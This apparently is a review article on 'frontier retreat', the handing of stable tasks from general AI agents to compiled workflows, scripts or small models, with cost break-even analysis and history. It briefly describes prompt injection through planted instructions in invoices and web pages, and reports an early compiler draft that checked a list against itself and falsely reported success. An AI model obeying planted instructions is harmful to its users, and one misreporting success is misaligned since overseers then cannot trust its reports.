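# Frontier retreat in AI deployment: when a capable system should hand a task back to narrower, verifiable tools, and how to measure the handoff

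## What it means to hand a task back

Frontier retreat is the practice of handing a task from a capable general AI system to a narrower tool once the task no longer needs open-ended reasoning. The term is not standard, and researchers publish most of the relevant work under other names, such as compiling agent traces or progressive crystallization. The idea is older than language models.

A small example shows most of what handing a task back involves. *Compiling Agent Traces into Typed Workflows for Cheaper and Faster Execution* (García-Carrasco, Sanchis and colleagues, 2026) describes a user who asks a phone assistant every week to move the wake-up alarm half an hour later and switch off the others, because the next day is a holiday. The alarm, the size of the shift and the day vary from week to week, but the procedure is always to read the alarms, find the one the user means, compute the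 new time, set it, disable the rest and confirm.

The assistant is an agent, a large language model together with tools, which are functions that fetch information or change something outside the model. *Sapien* (2026), a paper on policy controls for agents, describes the loop in which they run. A control program called the harness gives the model the user's request and the history of tool calls so far. The model outputs either the next call or a statement that the task is finished. If it outputs a call, the harness supplies the result and the cycle repeats. An agent or model that can attempt a task whatever its form or wording is a *general system*. The basic version of the assistant keeps nothing from last week, so every week it looks through the available operations, reads their documentation, tries a call, checks what happened and corrects itself. The user pays each time for the agent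 to rediscover the same procedure.

Each run leaves a *trace*. *TraceCompiler* (El Yadouni and Li, 2026) formally defines a trace as a tuple (c, u, e₁ … eₙ, y, z), where c is the system context, u is the user's request, e₁ … eₙ is the sequence of events, y is the final output and z is some metadata. The events include tool calls with their arguments, results, errors and human approvals. Real logs often contain less, and many record a call's arguments but not its result.

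Comparing several weeks of alarm traces can reveal a *stable task*, one whose procedure stays the same from one request to the next while only the data change. A programmer, or the agent itself, can then write a *narrow tool* for it, which is a component limited to one task, such as a program, a rule set, a decision tree or a small specialised model. Moving the task, or a single request, from the general system to the narrow tool is a *handback*. Moving it the other way is a *fallback*. A handback needs a fallback because a fixed script, as García-Carrasco and colleagues point out, costs almost nothing to run but will probably break as soon as the user phrases the request differently and names another alarm.

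Before the tool may take over, it must pass a *gate*, a set of tests on the tool as a whole. After that, a *guard* decides on each request or step whether the tool may act. Both exist because of mistakes in the tool and because of *drift*, a change over time in the requests or the environment that makes a once-correct tool wrong. Suppose a software update makes the phone store alarm times in a different time zone. The tool then makes a *silent error*, a wrong result with no sign of failure, by setting the alarm an hour off and reporting success.

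Three quantities describe how well a handback has gone. *Coverage* is the share of requests that the narrow tool handles. The *break-even count* is the number of runs after which the tool has saved as many resources as were used to build it. *Parity* is agreement between the tool's results and those of the general system it replaces. Parity is easy to mistake for correctness, but if the general system always misread "the day after tomorrow", a tool with perfect parity would return the wrong day too.

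### Two meanings of "frontier"

In most writing on AI, the frontier is the edge of what AI can do. *Frontier AI Safety and Governance 2026* (2026) uses the word for the most capable models and for systems that combine models with tools and environments. In *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier*, Margondai, Rader and colleagues (2026) call that edge jagged because AI outperforms human experts on some well-specified tasks, while people are still clearly better at others.

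In frontier retreat, the frontier is the boundary around tasks that still need open-ended reasoning each time they come up, either because nobody has worked out a fixed procedure for them or because none exists. Retreating from it doesn't involve a model getting weaker or a company going back to an older one, as retreating from the frontier of model capability would. A task can be well within the reach of current models and still need fresh thought every time, such as writing a letter to a bereaved friend. A hard scheduling problem might need the best available model to find a solution method, which a short program could then run for years without any model.

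A task can stop needing open-ended reasoning while models keep improving, and a better model may well speed this up by finding a procedure sooner. Whether to hand the task back depends on evidence about the task. *Progressive Crystallization* (Malik, 2026) makes this explicit for a system that resolves network incidents at Microsoft. Each permission to run unattended covers one class of playbook (a stored procedure for one kind of incident) and one type of action, and depends on their record. Switching to a more capable model does not by itself extend that permission.

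### Deferral up, across and down

A system can pass a request up to a stronger model, across to a person, or down to a narrower tool. Routers and cascades both pass requests up. A router chooses between a strong and a weak model for each request, while a cascade lets a cheap model answer first and escalates when the answer does not seem trustworthy. A system passes a request across by asking a person for approval or asking them a question. Malik's agents look things up freely but pause for a human before they change anything. El Yadouni and Li reserve a human step for an irreversible action for which the traces leave some value unsettled, although neither of their worked cases produced such an action.

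Frontier retreat is deferral down, to a narrower tool. Like the other kinds of deferral, it requires judging for each request which party should do the work, and that judgement can be wrong in any direction. But the reason for deferring is different. A weak model escalates because the question may be too hard for it, and an agent asks a person because it lacks knowledge or authority. A general system hands off the alarm task even though it can do the task well.

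Deferral down also calls for the opposite response to doubt. A cascade can safely pass on a request when in doubt, but passing one to a narrow tool is risky, so doubt is a reason for the general system to keep it. El Yadouni and Li explain that a request wrongly kept takes one more agent run, which it would have taken without the tool anyway, while a request wrongly dispatched may trigger the wrong procedure. A narrow tool also has to be built, tested, monitored and eventually withdrawn, whereas a stronger model or a colleague is already available. Deferral down therefore raises questions that the large literature on model routing does not settle. That literature is still relevant, because every fallback is a deferral up.

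Jaber and Jaber (2026) argue that sending easy requests to a cheaper general model is not the same as handing the task back, because the model still works out every answer afresh and a year of use produces no tool. Their paper, *AUTO*, describes a compiler for agent behaviour from the company RightNow AI. A small model trained for one task, however, counts as a narrow tool.

### Degrees of verifiability

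People often want a narrow tool because they can verify it, but verification can be weak or strong. A weak form is checking a result. For example, a phone's alarm list shows whether the right alarm will ring at the right time. This check works equally well whether an agent or a script changed the alarm, but it doesn't show whether either will get the alarm right next week.

People can test a program on a hundred past requests before it touches a live phone, although the tests cover only the cases that somebody thought to include. They can test an agent too, but it may handle the same request differently on the next attempt. Malik puts the reproducibility of agent-led runs at about 50 percent and that of fully deterministic playbooks at 100 percent. The 50 percent looks like a rule of thumb, since Malik describes no measurement behind it, but deterministic playbooks are still more reproducible.

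People can learn something about the remaining cases from code they can read and analyse before it runs. The workflows of García-Carrasco and colleagues are graphs that specify every operation, every point at which a model must make a choice, and the branch that follows from each answer. Their engine will not start a run if the graph names an operation that nobody has supplied, so this fault appears before any alarm has changed rather than halfway through the run. As they caution, inspection does not make a workflow correct, but it does show a reviewer what to review.

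The strong end of the scale is a property that someone can prove for every possible input, for instance that the program always leaves exactly one alarm switched on. A proof needs an exact statement of the property, but nobody can state exactly which alarm a sleepy user had in mind. Engineers can more easily guarantee a limit on what the tool can access. Jaber and Jaber package their tools as WebAssembly modules, a format that runs inside a sealed environment, and the loader rejects any module that requires access beyond its declared list. A module with no outside access cannot send an email, whatever bugs it contains, though it can still return the wrong time.

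Some narrow tools are easier to verify than others. A short program can reach the top of the scale and a modest decision tree is at least readable, but a small neural network mostly has to be checked with tests. Malik objects to fine-tuning (further training of a model on one task) on related grounds, because it yields a smaller model that is still probabilistic. Making a tool narrower usually makes it cheaper, but whether it also makes it easier to verify depends on how the tool is built.

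### Ancestors

The closest precedent is SOAR, a symbolic AI program from the 1980s that was meant as an architecture for general intelligence and stored its knowledge as if-then rules. *Chunking in Soar* (Laird, Rosenbloom and Newell, 1985) explains how the program turned the results of its reasoning into new rules. When its existing rules did not settle what to do next, SOAR reached an impasse, set up a subgoal and searched for an answer. If the search succeeded, SOAR wrote a new rule, called a chunk. The chunk's conditions were the features of the original situation that the search had consulted, and its action was the answer found. SOAR replaced the labels of particular objects with variables and left constants alone, much as a tool-builder today would replace "alarm 7" with "the alarm the user named". When a similar situation came up, the chunk fired and SOAR did not have to search again.

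*Varieties of Learning in Soar* (Steier, Laird and colleagues, 1987) reports that in a program for configuring VAX computers, learned rules, called chunks, shortened later runs on the same task by a factor of 20 to 200 but helped little on different tasks. Some chunks were also too general. They came from answers that had depended on the search running out of things to try, and including that condition in the rule would have taken too much computation, so the rule could fire where it did not belong. Architectures of the period also differed in how much experience they required before using a new rule. *An Analysis and Comparison of ACT-R and Soar* (2022) explains that Soar could use a chunk after one success, while its relative ACT-R had to learn a rule several times before using it.

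Programming by demonstration started from the user's actions instead of the machine's reasoning. For *Programming by Example*, Halbert (1984) built a system that recorded a sequence of actions in an office program and could replay it. Eager, which Cypher (1991) developed at Apple, could also generalise from the actions it recorded. It monitored users' actions in HyperCard, and when it detected a repeating pattern, it highlighted in green the item it predicted they would click next. A user who saw that the predictions were correct could click an icon to have Eager write a program to finish the job. Seven people tried it without instruction. Most worked out what it was doing, but all were uncomfortable giving up control when it took over, so Cypher added backup copies and a mode that paused before each step. Eager could not handle conditional branches or repetitions spread out over time, so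 it could not have automated the weekly alarm.

Process mining reconstructs a procedure from the event logs of an organisation's computer systems. Agent traces are richer than these logs, because the arguments of a tool call can show that one step used the output of another, while neighbouring entries in a log may be adjacent by accident. Robotic process automation skips the reconstruction and imitates a user's mouse and keyboard actions on tasks that *What is Business Process Automation Anyway?* (2025) describes as repetitive and following regular patterns. It needs no change to the underlying systems, but it breaks easily when the screens change. In *Process Mining and RPA*, van der Aalst calls it "the poor man's workflow management solution" because it costs less than traditional automation. Van der Aalst also gives process mining a key role in deciding which routines to automate.

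*A New Framework for Machine Intelligence* (Torres Montoya, 2018) gives the general argument for a division of labour. It treats intelligence as a measure of adaptability and performance as a measure of specialisation. Torres Montoya imagines a system that recognises which of several known situations it is in and looks up the best solution. This system will outperform one that has to search for solutions, but only the one that searches is intelligent. The purpose of general intelligence is therefore to find some solution and, "if needed, to create an efficient narrow one". The paper's prototype, which compares Wikipedia articles, does not test this claim, but the imagined look-up system roughly describes a guard with a set of narrow tools behind it.

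Current papers describe this process in different terms. Malik calls a playbook's move towards fixed code "promotion" and its move back towards the agent "demotion". Jaber and Jaber, who trace their work to SOAR's chunks, call a narrow tool a "cognition binary" and the fallback of a single request a "deopt" (after the compiler term deoptimisation). They call the whole cycle of falling back, recording and rebuilding a "ratchet". El Yadouni and Li, like García-Carrasco and colleagues, describe their work simply as compiling traces into workflows.

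## Why hand a task back, and when it pays

The most obvious reason to hand a task back is to save money and time. People may also want the same result every time, a procedure they can inspect before it runs, tighter permissions, or less exposure to instructions hidden in the data. Any narrow tool offers some of these benefits, but others come only with ordinary code and can be missing from a small trained model or a program that calls a language model for one step.

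### What each kind of tool offers

Agents are expensive largely because they reread the instructions and history at every model call, as Ni, Wang and colleagues explain in *How Much Skill Orchestration Can LLM Agents Compile Away?* (2026). A typical request in their tests took 14 calls. García-Carrasco and colleagues tested an agent that read about 90,000 tokens (the word fragments by which providers charge) per run. Their compiled workflows read 452, and the median run was 98 times cheaper and 76 times faster.

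Small models save money too, though usually less. Belcak and colleagues argue in *Small Language Models are the Future of Agentic AI* (2025) that agents mostly use language models for a few repetitive jobs, which small models can do more cheaply. *Exstill* (2026), a paper on a processor for running language models, cites their estimate that a model with 7 billion parameters costs 10 to 30 times less to serve than one with 70 to 175 billion. In *Iterate on an LLM, Serve on an SLM* (2026), a tuned model with 8 billion parameters cost $0.19 to $0.38 per thousand decisions, against $1.90 to $7.70 for the large model used to train it. The lower figures assume a constantly busy graphics processor, which would cost just as much when idle.

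Only ordinary code reliably gives the same result every time, provided that nothing it reads has changed. *Compiled AI* (Trooskens, Sharma and colleagues, 2026) reports 100 percent reproducibility for generated programs and 95 percent for direct calls to a model, even at its least random setting. The tuned 8-billion-parameter model had a consistency score of 0.913, the highest of the models in its comparison but still below 1. But a program with a mistake in it will repeat that mistake on every matching request.

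Code is also easier to inspect before it runs. Reviewers can scan it for known faults and trace each decision to a line, though this may be tedious. A standard measure of branching averaged 23.8 in the programs that Trooskens and colleagues generated, compared with 8 in code that people write. Developers can still learn from testing a small neural network. In *Why Public Service AI Governance Frameworks Risk Failing*, Relins and Birks (2026) point out that a model with one task and a fixed set of outputs has an error rate, which developers can calculate and break down by ethnicity, age or sex.

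Any narrow tool can run with fewer permissions, because the software around it enforces the limits. *A case for specialisation in non-human entities* (El-Mhamdi, Hoang and Tighanimine, 2025) applies the principle of least privilege, which gives each part of a system only the access its job requires. A model that classifies documents needs the documents and some computing power, but not the internet, the webcam or the keyboard. Engineers can restrict an agent too, but an agent that might receive any task needs the permissions for all of them. Tight permissions do not make a tool's output safe, however. If another program emails whatever a language model writes, an attacker can use the model to spread a spam worm even if the model has no access to the mail system.

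That attack is a form of prompt injection, in which someone plants instructions in a web page, invoice or message that a model will later read. A program that copies the total from an invoice cannot follow a planted instruction to pay someone else. If the program asks a language model to read the total, the instruction might make the model return a false total, but it cannot change which step comes next. A small language model that works from text is exposed in the same way, but if it can only choose among three labels, an attacker can at worst make it return the wrong one. Ordinary code has its own weaknesses, such as database queries that run whatever a user types into a form. Trooskens and colleagues' scanner for such faults caught 15 of 20 vulnerable samples.

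### The break-even count

A narrow tool costs money before it saves any. Let C be the cost of building it, a the cost of one agent run and r the cost of one tool run. After n runs the agent has cost na, and the tool has cost C + nr. The two are equal when

n = C / (a − r),

which is the break-even count. If r is as large as a, the tool never repays its cost.

García-Carrasco and colleagues calculated how many runs a workflow needs to repay the cost of building it for three tasks in AppWorld, a simulated set of everyday apps. One task is to follow every artist in a given genre who has at least a given number of followers. Building the workflow for it cost $0.110, an agent run cost $0.002247 and a workflow run cost $0.000023. Each workflow run therefore saves $0.002224, which repays the building cost by the 50th run (0.110 / 0.002224 = 49.5). The alarm task took 41 runs, and a task that removes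 songs by release date took 31.

Because r is tiny, a cheaper workflow run would hardly change these counts. C matters more, including whether it covers the agent runs that supplied the traces. Compiling the artists workflow cost only $0.070, and the traces account for the rest of C. If users wanted those runs anyway, their cost is irrelevant to the decision, and the count falls to 32. By the paper's own accounting, none of the three workflows would have repaid its cost within the study, because the benchmark produced only 24 to 27 distinct instances of each task.

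Other published break-even counts range from about one run to several million. Trooskens and colleagues counted tokens rather than dollars. Generating a program took 9,600 tokens, and each model call it replaces takes 552, so the program uses fewer tokens overall after about 17 transactions. *AutoRPA* (2026) and *When to Compile a Computer-Use Agent?* (Ming, Xu and colleagues, 2026) deal with programs that operate graphical interfaces. *Comparison of techniques for fine-tuning open-weight models for entity extraction* (2026) uses a small trained model to pull findings out of radiology reports, and *Distilling Foundation Models for Agentic What-If Reasoning* (2026) divides the work on each query between small trained models and a large one.

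| Source | Narrow tool | What C includes | Break-even count |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ni and colleagues | Programs mixed with written steps | Compiling, with repairs and failed attempts | 1.1 or 1.5 reuses, depending on the model |
| *AutoRPA* | Interface programs | Tokens for building | About 4 tasks |
| Ming and colleagues | Interface programs | One successful build | 1.4 to 15.5 uses |
| Ming and colleagues | Interface programs | The same build plus three agent runs | 4.4 to 18.7 uses |
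| Trooskens and colleagues | Generated code | Tokens for generating the code | About 17 transactions |
| García-Carrasco and colleagues | Workflows | Traces and compiling | 31, 41 and 50 runs |
| *Comparison of techniques for fine-tuning open-weight models for entity extraction* | Small model | Labels and training | About 900 reports a year for three years |
| *Distilling Foundation Models for Agentic What-If Reasoning* | Small models | A $500 graphics card | About 4.71 million queries |

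Tools need the fewest reuses to recover their build cost on tasks where the agent is expensive. In tests by Ni and colleagues with Claude Sonnet 4.6, an agent run cost $0.90 on average and compiling a tool from it cost about $0.77, so a single reuse nearly recovered the build cost. But for the artists task, C was 49 times the cost of an agent run.

Ni and colleagues also kept C low by compiling from a single trace, but the count leaves out the errors this caused. Three of their tools had values from the original request fixed in the code and gave wrong answers when the request changed. Using no trace at all didn't save tokens overall. The compiler had to guess details such as file locations, and compiling and running once typically took 1.24 times as many tokens as the agent alone.

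For small models, the break-even count depends heavily on the cost of hardware and labels. The radiology figure includes only the cost of the processor time used, while the figure in the last row includes the cost of a whole graphics card for a system that saves about a hundredth of a cent per query. *Confidence Is Not a Promise* (2026) states that L labels at a price c each are worth buying only if Lc is no more than Np, the cost of sending all N decisions to a commercial model at price p each. A large model labelled the 2,000 radiology reports for $4.88. If people had labelled them at a dollar each, the break-even count would have risen from about 2,700 reports to nearly 900,000.

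### Failed builds, changed tasks and people's time

Failed attempts to build a tool also use tokens. Nine of the 20 attempts that Ming and colleagues recorded produced no usable program. They estimate the total tokens needed to get one as C + (1/p − 1)F, where C is the number of tokens a successful attempt uses, p is the chance that an attempt succeeds, and F is the number of tokens a failed attempt uses. With one of their models, DeepSeek Flash, three of the six fully recorded attempts succeeded. The median success used 259,000 tokens and the median failure 1,701,000. With p at one half, a builder should expect one failure per success and a total of 1.96 million tokens, over seven times the number used by the success alone. This is a rough illustration, since the successes and failures were on different tasks, but the counts in the table for Ming and colleagues leave out failures.

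A tool can also stop working before it pays for itself. If a change to the artists task breaks the tool after 30 runs, it will have saved only $0.067, leaving the user $0.043 worse off than with the agent. If a replacement costs as much to build as the original, the two tools need a total of 99 runs to break even.

Ming and colleagues assume such a change has a fixed chance h of happening on every run, which gives the tool an average life of 1/h runs. Other failures aside, building the tool is worthwhile on average only if 1/h is greater than the break-even count. Even then, a tool may stop working before it breaks even. With h at 1 percent, a tool lasts 100 runs on average, twice the 50 that the artists tool needs, but about 40 percent of such tools would stop working within their first 50 runs.

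Their proposed rule is to build the tool when the expected savings exceed the expected cost, including failures, and to estimate future use from how often the task has come up so far. They simulated the rule using the sequence of events in two business logs and two streams of Wikipedia edits. It cut token costs by 17 percent on average compared with always using the agent. Building as soon as enough traces existed cost 36 percent more than following the rule. On one of the logs, which recorded the treatment of sepsis patients, using the agent alone was slightly cheaper than following the rule.

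These figures cover computing but not people's time, which can easily cost more. If someone paid $60 an hour spends ten minutes testing the artists tool, C rises from $0.11 to $10.11 and the break-even count rises from 50 runs to 4,546, or 87 years of weekly requests. The same ten minutes would raise the count for an average tool in the Sonnet tests from about 1 to 15. Human review is affordable when each agent run costs a dollar, but it isn't worth its cost when a run costs a fifth of a cent, unless the task is very common or one review covers many tools.

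The cost of upkeep is harder to recover than that of a one-off test because it recurs. If upkeep costs u per run, the number of runs needed to break even becomes C / (a − r − u), and the tool never repays its cost if u is at least a − r. At the same wage, one minute of attention a month would use up the savings from 450 runs of the artists tool.

### The case for specialised systems

Relins and Birks would prefer a narrow tool even if it saved no money. They propose a rule for policing called technological parsimony, under which police should use a narrow tool if it can deal with the problem and the data, methods and expertise to build it are available. Otherwise, police should record why a narrow tool won't do before adopting a general one. Relins and Birks reason that developers cannot build a narrow model without defining the task, examining the data and measuring the errors. With a general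 model, an organisation can write a prompt and start using it without doing any of this.

The rule treats a whole system as general if a general model performs even one step, so a program that uses a large language model to read each invoice would not qualify as narrow. The rule is less clear about code that a general model wrote but does not run. Such code is easy to test, but a compiler can produce it without anyone doing the work Relins and Birks value, which is defining the task and looking at the data.

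El-Mhamdi and colleagues draw their argument from software engineering. Engineers divide a complex system into modules so that they can test and attack each one separately, and sometimes prove it correct. Because SHA-256, a function that turns any file into a short fingerprint, does a single job, researchers have been able to study it thoroughly for decades. El-Mhamdi and colleagues add that general models need varied training data, much of it from the web, and that malicious or private material is harder to spot in a varied collection.

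*Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (Bengio, Cohen and colleagues, 2025) is about far more powerful systems. It suggests reducing the danger by limiting what an AI knows, what it can do and how far ahead it can plan. An ordinary script is extremely limited in all three. Handing tasks to scripts leaves less work for an agent with broader abilities, but it only partly achieves the paper's goal because the agent remains as the fallback.

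*AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence* (Goldfeder, Wyder and colleagues, 2026) argues that a system that puts all its resources into one task should do it better than a system that spreads them over many, and gives the protein-structure program AlphaFold as an example. It also cites the "no free lunch" theorem, which shows that no learning method is best on every possible problem. The theorem supports the argument less than it seems to, because the tasks people care about are a small and related subset of all possible problems. To justify a handback, though, the narrow tool only has to match a general system that already does the task well.

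### The case against

In 2019 Rich Sutton gave the name "the bitter lesson" to the observation that methods that scale with computing power tend to overtake methods built on human knowledge of a subject. El-Mhamdi and colleagues present a related objection from statistics. Stein's paradox shows that estimating three or more quantities together can reduce the total expected error, even if the quantities are unrelated. They reply that this result doesn't account for the computation required and assumes that all the data is safe to learn from.

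The bitter lesson applies to some handbacks. Trooskens and colleagues tried fixed text patterns on 5,680 invoices, many of them badly scanned and in varied layouts. The patterns extracted 20.3 percent of the key fields correctly, while a language model extracted 80.0 percent. The successful version used a model to read the fields and code for the rest.

The objection is weaker for tasks with a clear procedure. Goldfeder and colleagues accept the bitter lesson but distinguish knowledge of a subject from focus on it. Engineers may need to know less and less about proteins to build a system that predicts their structure, but the system will still gain from working only on proteins. In a handback, the general system usually writes the tool, so if general methods keep improving, the tools should improve too. The bitter lesson is also no reason to work out a known procedure again on every request.

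Falling prices weaken the case for a tool more directly, because a tool saves less as the agent gets cheaper. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) cites 9- to 900-fold yearly falls in the price of reaching a fixed benchmark score, although better algorithms account for only about a threefold fall on one science test. *The Economic Depreciation of Artificial Intelligence Capital* (2026) puts the fall at 71 percent a year after adjusting for quality. If the cost of an agent run fell steadily at that rate, a tool's total savings would never exceed about ten months of savings at today's prices. An artists tool that ran once a week would save the equivalent of 42 runs at today's prices, short of the 50 it needs to break even. At two runs a week, it would break even after about nine months instead of six.

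Few users will see their costs fall that fast. The same paper finds that prices fall mainly because new models arrive, while the posted prices of existing models barely change. The average price buyers paid fell by only 17 percent a year, and at that rate the weekly artists tool would pay for itself in just over a year. To get the larger reduction, a user has to keep moving the agent to new models and checking that it still works. Users who always want the most capable model may save even less, since *The Price of Progress* (2025) finds that benchmark progress slows when spending on each run stays fixed.

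Trooskens and colleagues answer the objection that AI prices are falling by arguing that companies' use of AI is growing faster, so total spending still rises. This is true of a company's budget, but it doesn't strengthen the case for building a tool for a task that comes up no more often than before. A better reply is that cheaper models also reduce C, so falling prices may be a reason to build the tool later rather than never. Lower prices also don't make an agent's results repeatable or stop it from obeying instructions hidden in an invoice.

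The burden of maintaining many small tools is a harder objection to answer. Ni and colleagues acknowledge that a growing collection needs a reliable way to choose the right tool and to withdraw tools when their surroundings change, but they leave both to future work. In the system that Ming and colleagues describe, a model chooses from a list of tools, and each one adds tokens to every request, even when it goes unused. They take a tool off the list after a period without use but keep it in storage, which limits the added tokens but not the human effort of maintaining the tools.

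El-Mhamdi and colleagues favour specialisation but warn that it can go too far. They call this hypertelia, a biological term for the growth of an organ until it hinders the animal, as when antlers become too heavy for a deer. A tool that fits one setting too closely may fail in any other, and automation makes it easy to produce many such tools. The practical answer is to build fewer of them, by letting one tool cover closely related requests and leaving rare tasks with the agent. How many tools an organisation can maintain is still unknown, because none of the counts in the table includes upkeep.

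## How repeated agent runs become narrow tools

A recording of a successful agent run makes a poor program because it includes failed attempts, documentation the agent read, and details that were correct only on the day of the run. El Yadouni and Li describe how to compile several such recordings into one program. Their compiler is a package of written instructions that a capable language model follows as it works through the recordings of a task.

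### Sorting and cleaning the traces

The procedure first groups traces of the same kind of request. Software converts each conversation into a list of numbers representing its content, giving the user's opening request double weight, and groups conversations with similar numbers. In doubtful cases it keeps groups apart, because mixing two tasks in one group can spoil the program for both, whereas splitting one task still yields two working programs.

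Grouping is also the part with the weakest evidence. On 720 simulated travel conversations, it left about half ungrouped and sorted the rest into 50 groups, 42 of which each covered a single travel category. El Yadouni and Li could not reproduce this result because they no longer had the version of the data behind it. Their closest attempt with the published data produced 12 groups that were much more mixed.

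Next, the compiler removes calls that the program will not need, such as looking up how an operation works or fetching a list that the agent never uses. Repeated calls are harder to judge, because an agent repeats a call both when the call fails and when the job requires it, so the compiler compares their arguments. If the arguments shift slightly until one call succeeds, the earlier calls were retries and the program needs only the last one. If each call searches for a different song, the program has to make them all. If only a page number changes, the agent was paging through one set of results and the program needs a loop.

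Across 56 recurring AppWorld tasks, a median of 51.4 percent of calls either looked up documentation or exactly repeated an earlier call. This figure is a rough guide to how many calls a compiler can remove. It excludes failed attempts whose arguments differed, and it includes some repeats that a program should keep, such as rereading a playlist to check that a change went through.

### Which call depends on which

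The compiler then has to work out which of the remaining calls must happen in order. An agent that reads the calendar and then the alarms may need the calendar to choose an alarm, or it may simply have had to start somewhere. El Yadouni and Li accept that a call *b* depends on an earlier call *a* only if both of these conditions hold:

- An argument of *b* contains a value that came from the output of *a*.
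- No other source could have supplied that value. Other sources include the user's words, stored settings, a tool's default values and every other call before *b*.

If another source is plausible, the compiler records the dependency as "suspected" and does not use it to set the order. For each dependency it accepts, it lists the value, the presumed source and the alternatives it ruled out, so a reviewer can check the reasoning.

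Suppose a user pastes in some text and the agent passes it to three analysis tools. A compiler that only matched values might chain the tools together because they all handle the same text. The rule traces the text back to the user, so the tools stay independent. It can also trace a value to a call much earlier in the run. In one AppWorld trace, the agent used a password from a call nine steps earlier, and the call just before that use had only fetched documentation.

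El Yadouni and Li tested a simplified version of the rule on 15,775 known dependencies in the travel conversations. Of the dependencies it reported, 92.8 percent were real (precision), and it found 94.3 percent of the real ones (recall). Assuming that every call depends on the previous call gave a precision of only 58.4 percent.

These figures provide little evidence about the second condition, however. The simplified version rules out only calls that used the value, which leaves an average of 8.2 possible sources, and then picks the most recent. Picking one of the same sources at random lowered precision to 0.403, so the accuracy came mostly from choosing the latest call. A language model applying the full rule got 248 of 250 dependencies right, but this was a single run, and El Yadouni and Li did not publish its individual answers. They also report a precision of 0.993 for login tokens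 in AppWorld, but that test is partly circular because they had to reconstruct the missing tokens using an assumption that the rule shares.

Once the compiler knows the dependencies, it classifies every argument by where its value comes from. In the alarm task, "half an hour" comes from the user, the alarm's identifier comes from an earlier call, and the new time comes from a calculation. Other values are constants, though a constant can be hard to recognise. A password may stay the same for months, but the token that the phone returns after a login expires, so the program has to fetch a new one. The program should call a model only for a value that fits none of these categories and requires judgement.

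The compiler can now write the program. It orders calls only where it has found a dependency, lets the others run in parallel, and checks the resulting program against its own analysis. If it cannot repair a faulty program within a set number of attempts, it rejects that program.

### A money request and a refusal

El Yadouni and Li compiled three traces of an agent requesting money through the payment app Venmo into a program. The agent made 34 calls in total, while the program needed 11 for the same three requests, assuming the user was already logged in. In two traces the agent found the recipient among the user's Venmo friends, and in the third it searched the phone's contacts. Nothing in the traces explained the difference, so the compiler left the choice between friends and contacts to a model.

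The program was tested on each of the three requests in turn, using only the ways of finding a recipient that appeared in the traces of the other two. AppWorld ran seven checks on each result, and the program passed 15 of the 21. It passed all seven for two requests but only one for the third, whose trace was the only one to use the phone's contacts. Without them, the program could not find the recipient, so it stopped without requesting any money.

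This result reflects manual work as well as the compiler. El Yadouni and Li had no software for running the compiled workflow, so they translated it into calls by hand and wrote rules to replace the model's step. Their tests also showed that searching the phone's contacts would have worked for all three requests, although they had earlier claimed that the program needed both methods. A trace of an agent's run doesn't show whether the paths it didn't take would have succeeded.

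For another task, the compiler refused to write a program. The agent had used a to-do list of songs to update a Spotify playlist, but the logs used the same name for adding and removing songs and left out the songs' identifiers, so the compiler could not tell which change the agent had made. El Yadouni and Li classify both changes as irreversible. They instruct the compiler not to leave such a choice to a model at run time, reasoning that the model would have less evidence than the compiler. That is doubtful here, because the logs omitted the user's request, which a model at run time would normally have. Refusing is still the cautious choice, since the agent can keep doing the task itself. A more complete log might have made the refusal unnecessary. El Yadouni and Li tried only two of the 56 AppWorld tasks, so it is unknown how often the compiler would refuse.

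### Code, bounded choices and free text

García-Carrasco and colleagues classify workflow steps by what each can output. An EXECUTE step runs ordinary code. In a DECIDE step, a model chooses from a limited range of answers, such as options in a list or scores on a scale. In a GENERATE step, a model produces open-ended output, such as a paragraph of text.

A simplified version of their alarm workflow uses all three kinds of step. Code reads the alarms on the phone. In a DECIDE step, the model picks the alarm the user means from that list, or "none of these". If it picks "none of these", it writes an explanation in a GENERATE step and the run ends. Otherwise, it decides in a second DECIDE step whether to move the alarm earlier or later. Code then sets the new time, switches off the other alarms and reports that the task is complete. The workflow the compiler actually wrote had 14 code steps,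 two decisions and no free text.

The type of a step limits how thoroughly it can be checked. After a code step, a test can compare the phone's alarms with what they should be. After a DECIDE step, the engine that runs the workflow can reject an answer that isn't on the list, but it can't tell whether the model picked the wrong alarm. After a GENERATE step, the engine can check only the format. García-Carrasco and colleagues therefore never let free text determine which step comes next.

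A step can change type as the compiler is given more traces. In a workflow built from three traces, a GENERATE step extracted the year from requests such as "remove all songs released before 2021". In the workflow built from all the traces, a line of code extracted the year.

The compiler was another agent running the same model as the agent that produced the traces. It ran its drafts in a copy of AppWorld that contained the traced cases but not the test cases, and revised them until they changed the apps as the traced runs had. Some early drafts exposed gaps in the compiler's instructions. One rebuilt the list of artists from the traces, ran on that list instead of the real app, and reported success because it was checking the list against itself. Another made every change correctly but never signaled that it had finished, so AppWorld counted the task as incomplete. García-Carrasco and colleagues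 closed these gaps before the final experiment.

The final workflows solved all 30 test cases, ten for each of the alarms, artists and songs tasks, and the agent solved 29. This difference means little, since the agent's one failure was returning a time when the task called for no answer. The median workflow run cost $0.000023 and took 0.6 seconds, compared with $0.002276 and 46 seconds for the agent. The 98-fold saving in cost and 76-fold saving in time come from these medians. The test cases had new users, data and dates, but every instruction had also appeared in a trace, so the experiment does not show how the workflows would handle new wording.

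Replacing the agent with a workflow removes the agent's loop and has a cheap specialised model answer the few questions that remain. García-Carrasco and colleagues separated the effects of these two changes by running other versions on the same 30 cases.

| Version | Cases solved | Input tokens per run | Mean cost per run |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent | 29 | 90,021 | $0.002644 |
| Large model with all the traces in its prompt | 30 | 115,076 | $0.008056 |
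| Workflow, with a large model making the decisions | 30 | 255 | $0.000132 |
| Workflow, with a specialised model making the decisions | 30 | 452 | $0.000019 |

Using the large model for the decisions made the workflow about seven times more expensive, but it still cost only a twentieth as much as the agent, so most of the saving comes from removing the loop. Having the traces does not save money by itself. When the large model received all of them in its prompt, it wrote a correct program for every case in a single reply, but rereading them each time cost three times as much as running the agent.

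### Templates, specifications and maps

A compiler cannot determine from a single run what will vary next time. *FlashScript* (Sabouri, Hasanbeig and colleagues, 2026) compared programs written from a run with programs written from a template of the request. The programs are ordinary code that calls a model at fixed points. If an analyst asks every week to "update LA rentals and flag scams", the code might call a model to work out which sheet "LA" refers to, judge whether a listing is a scam and write the closing summary.

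Sabouri and colleagues reduce these calls in several ways. The program can store that "LA" means the Los Angeles sheet and call the model only for unfamiliar names. It can combine several independent questions into one call. It can also replace a model judgement with a rule, such as flagging any listing that asks for payment through Venmo before a visit, but that rule would miss a scammer who asked for gift cards.

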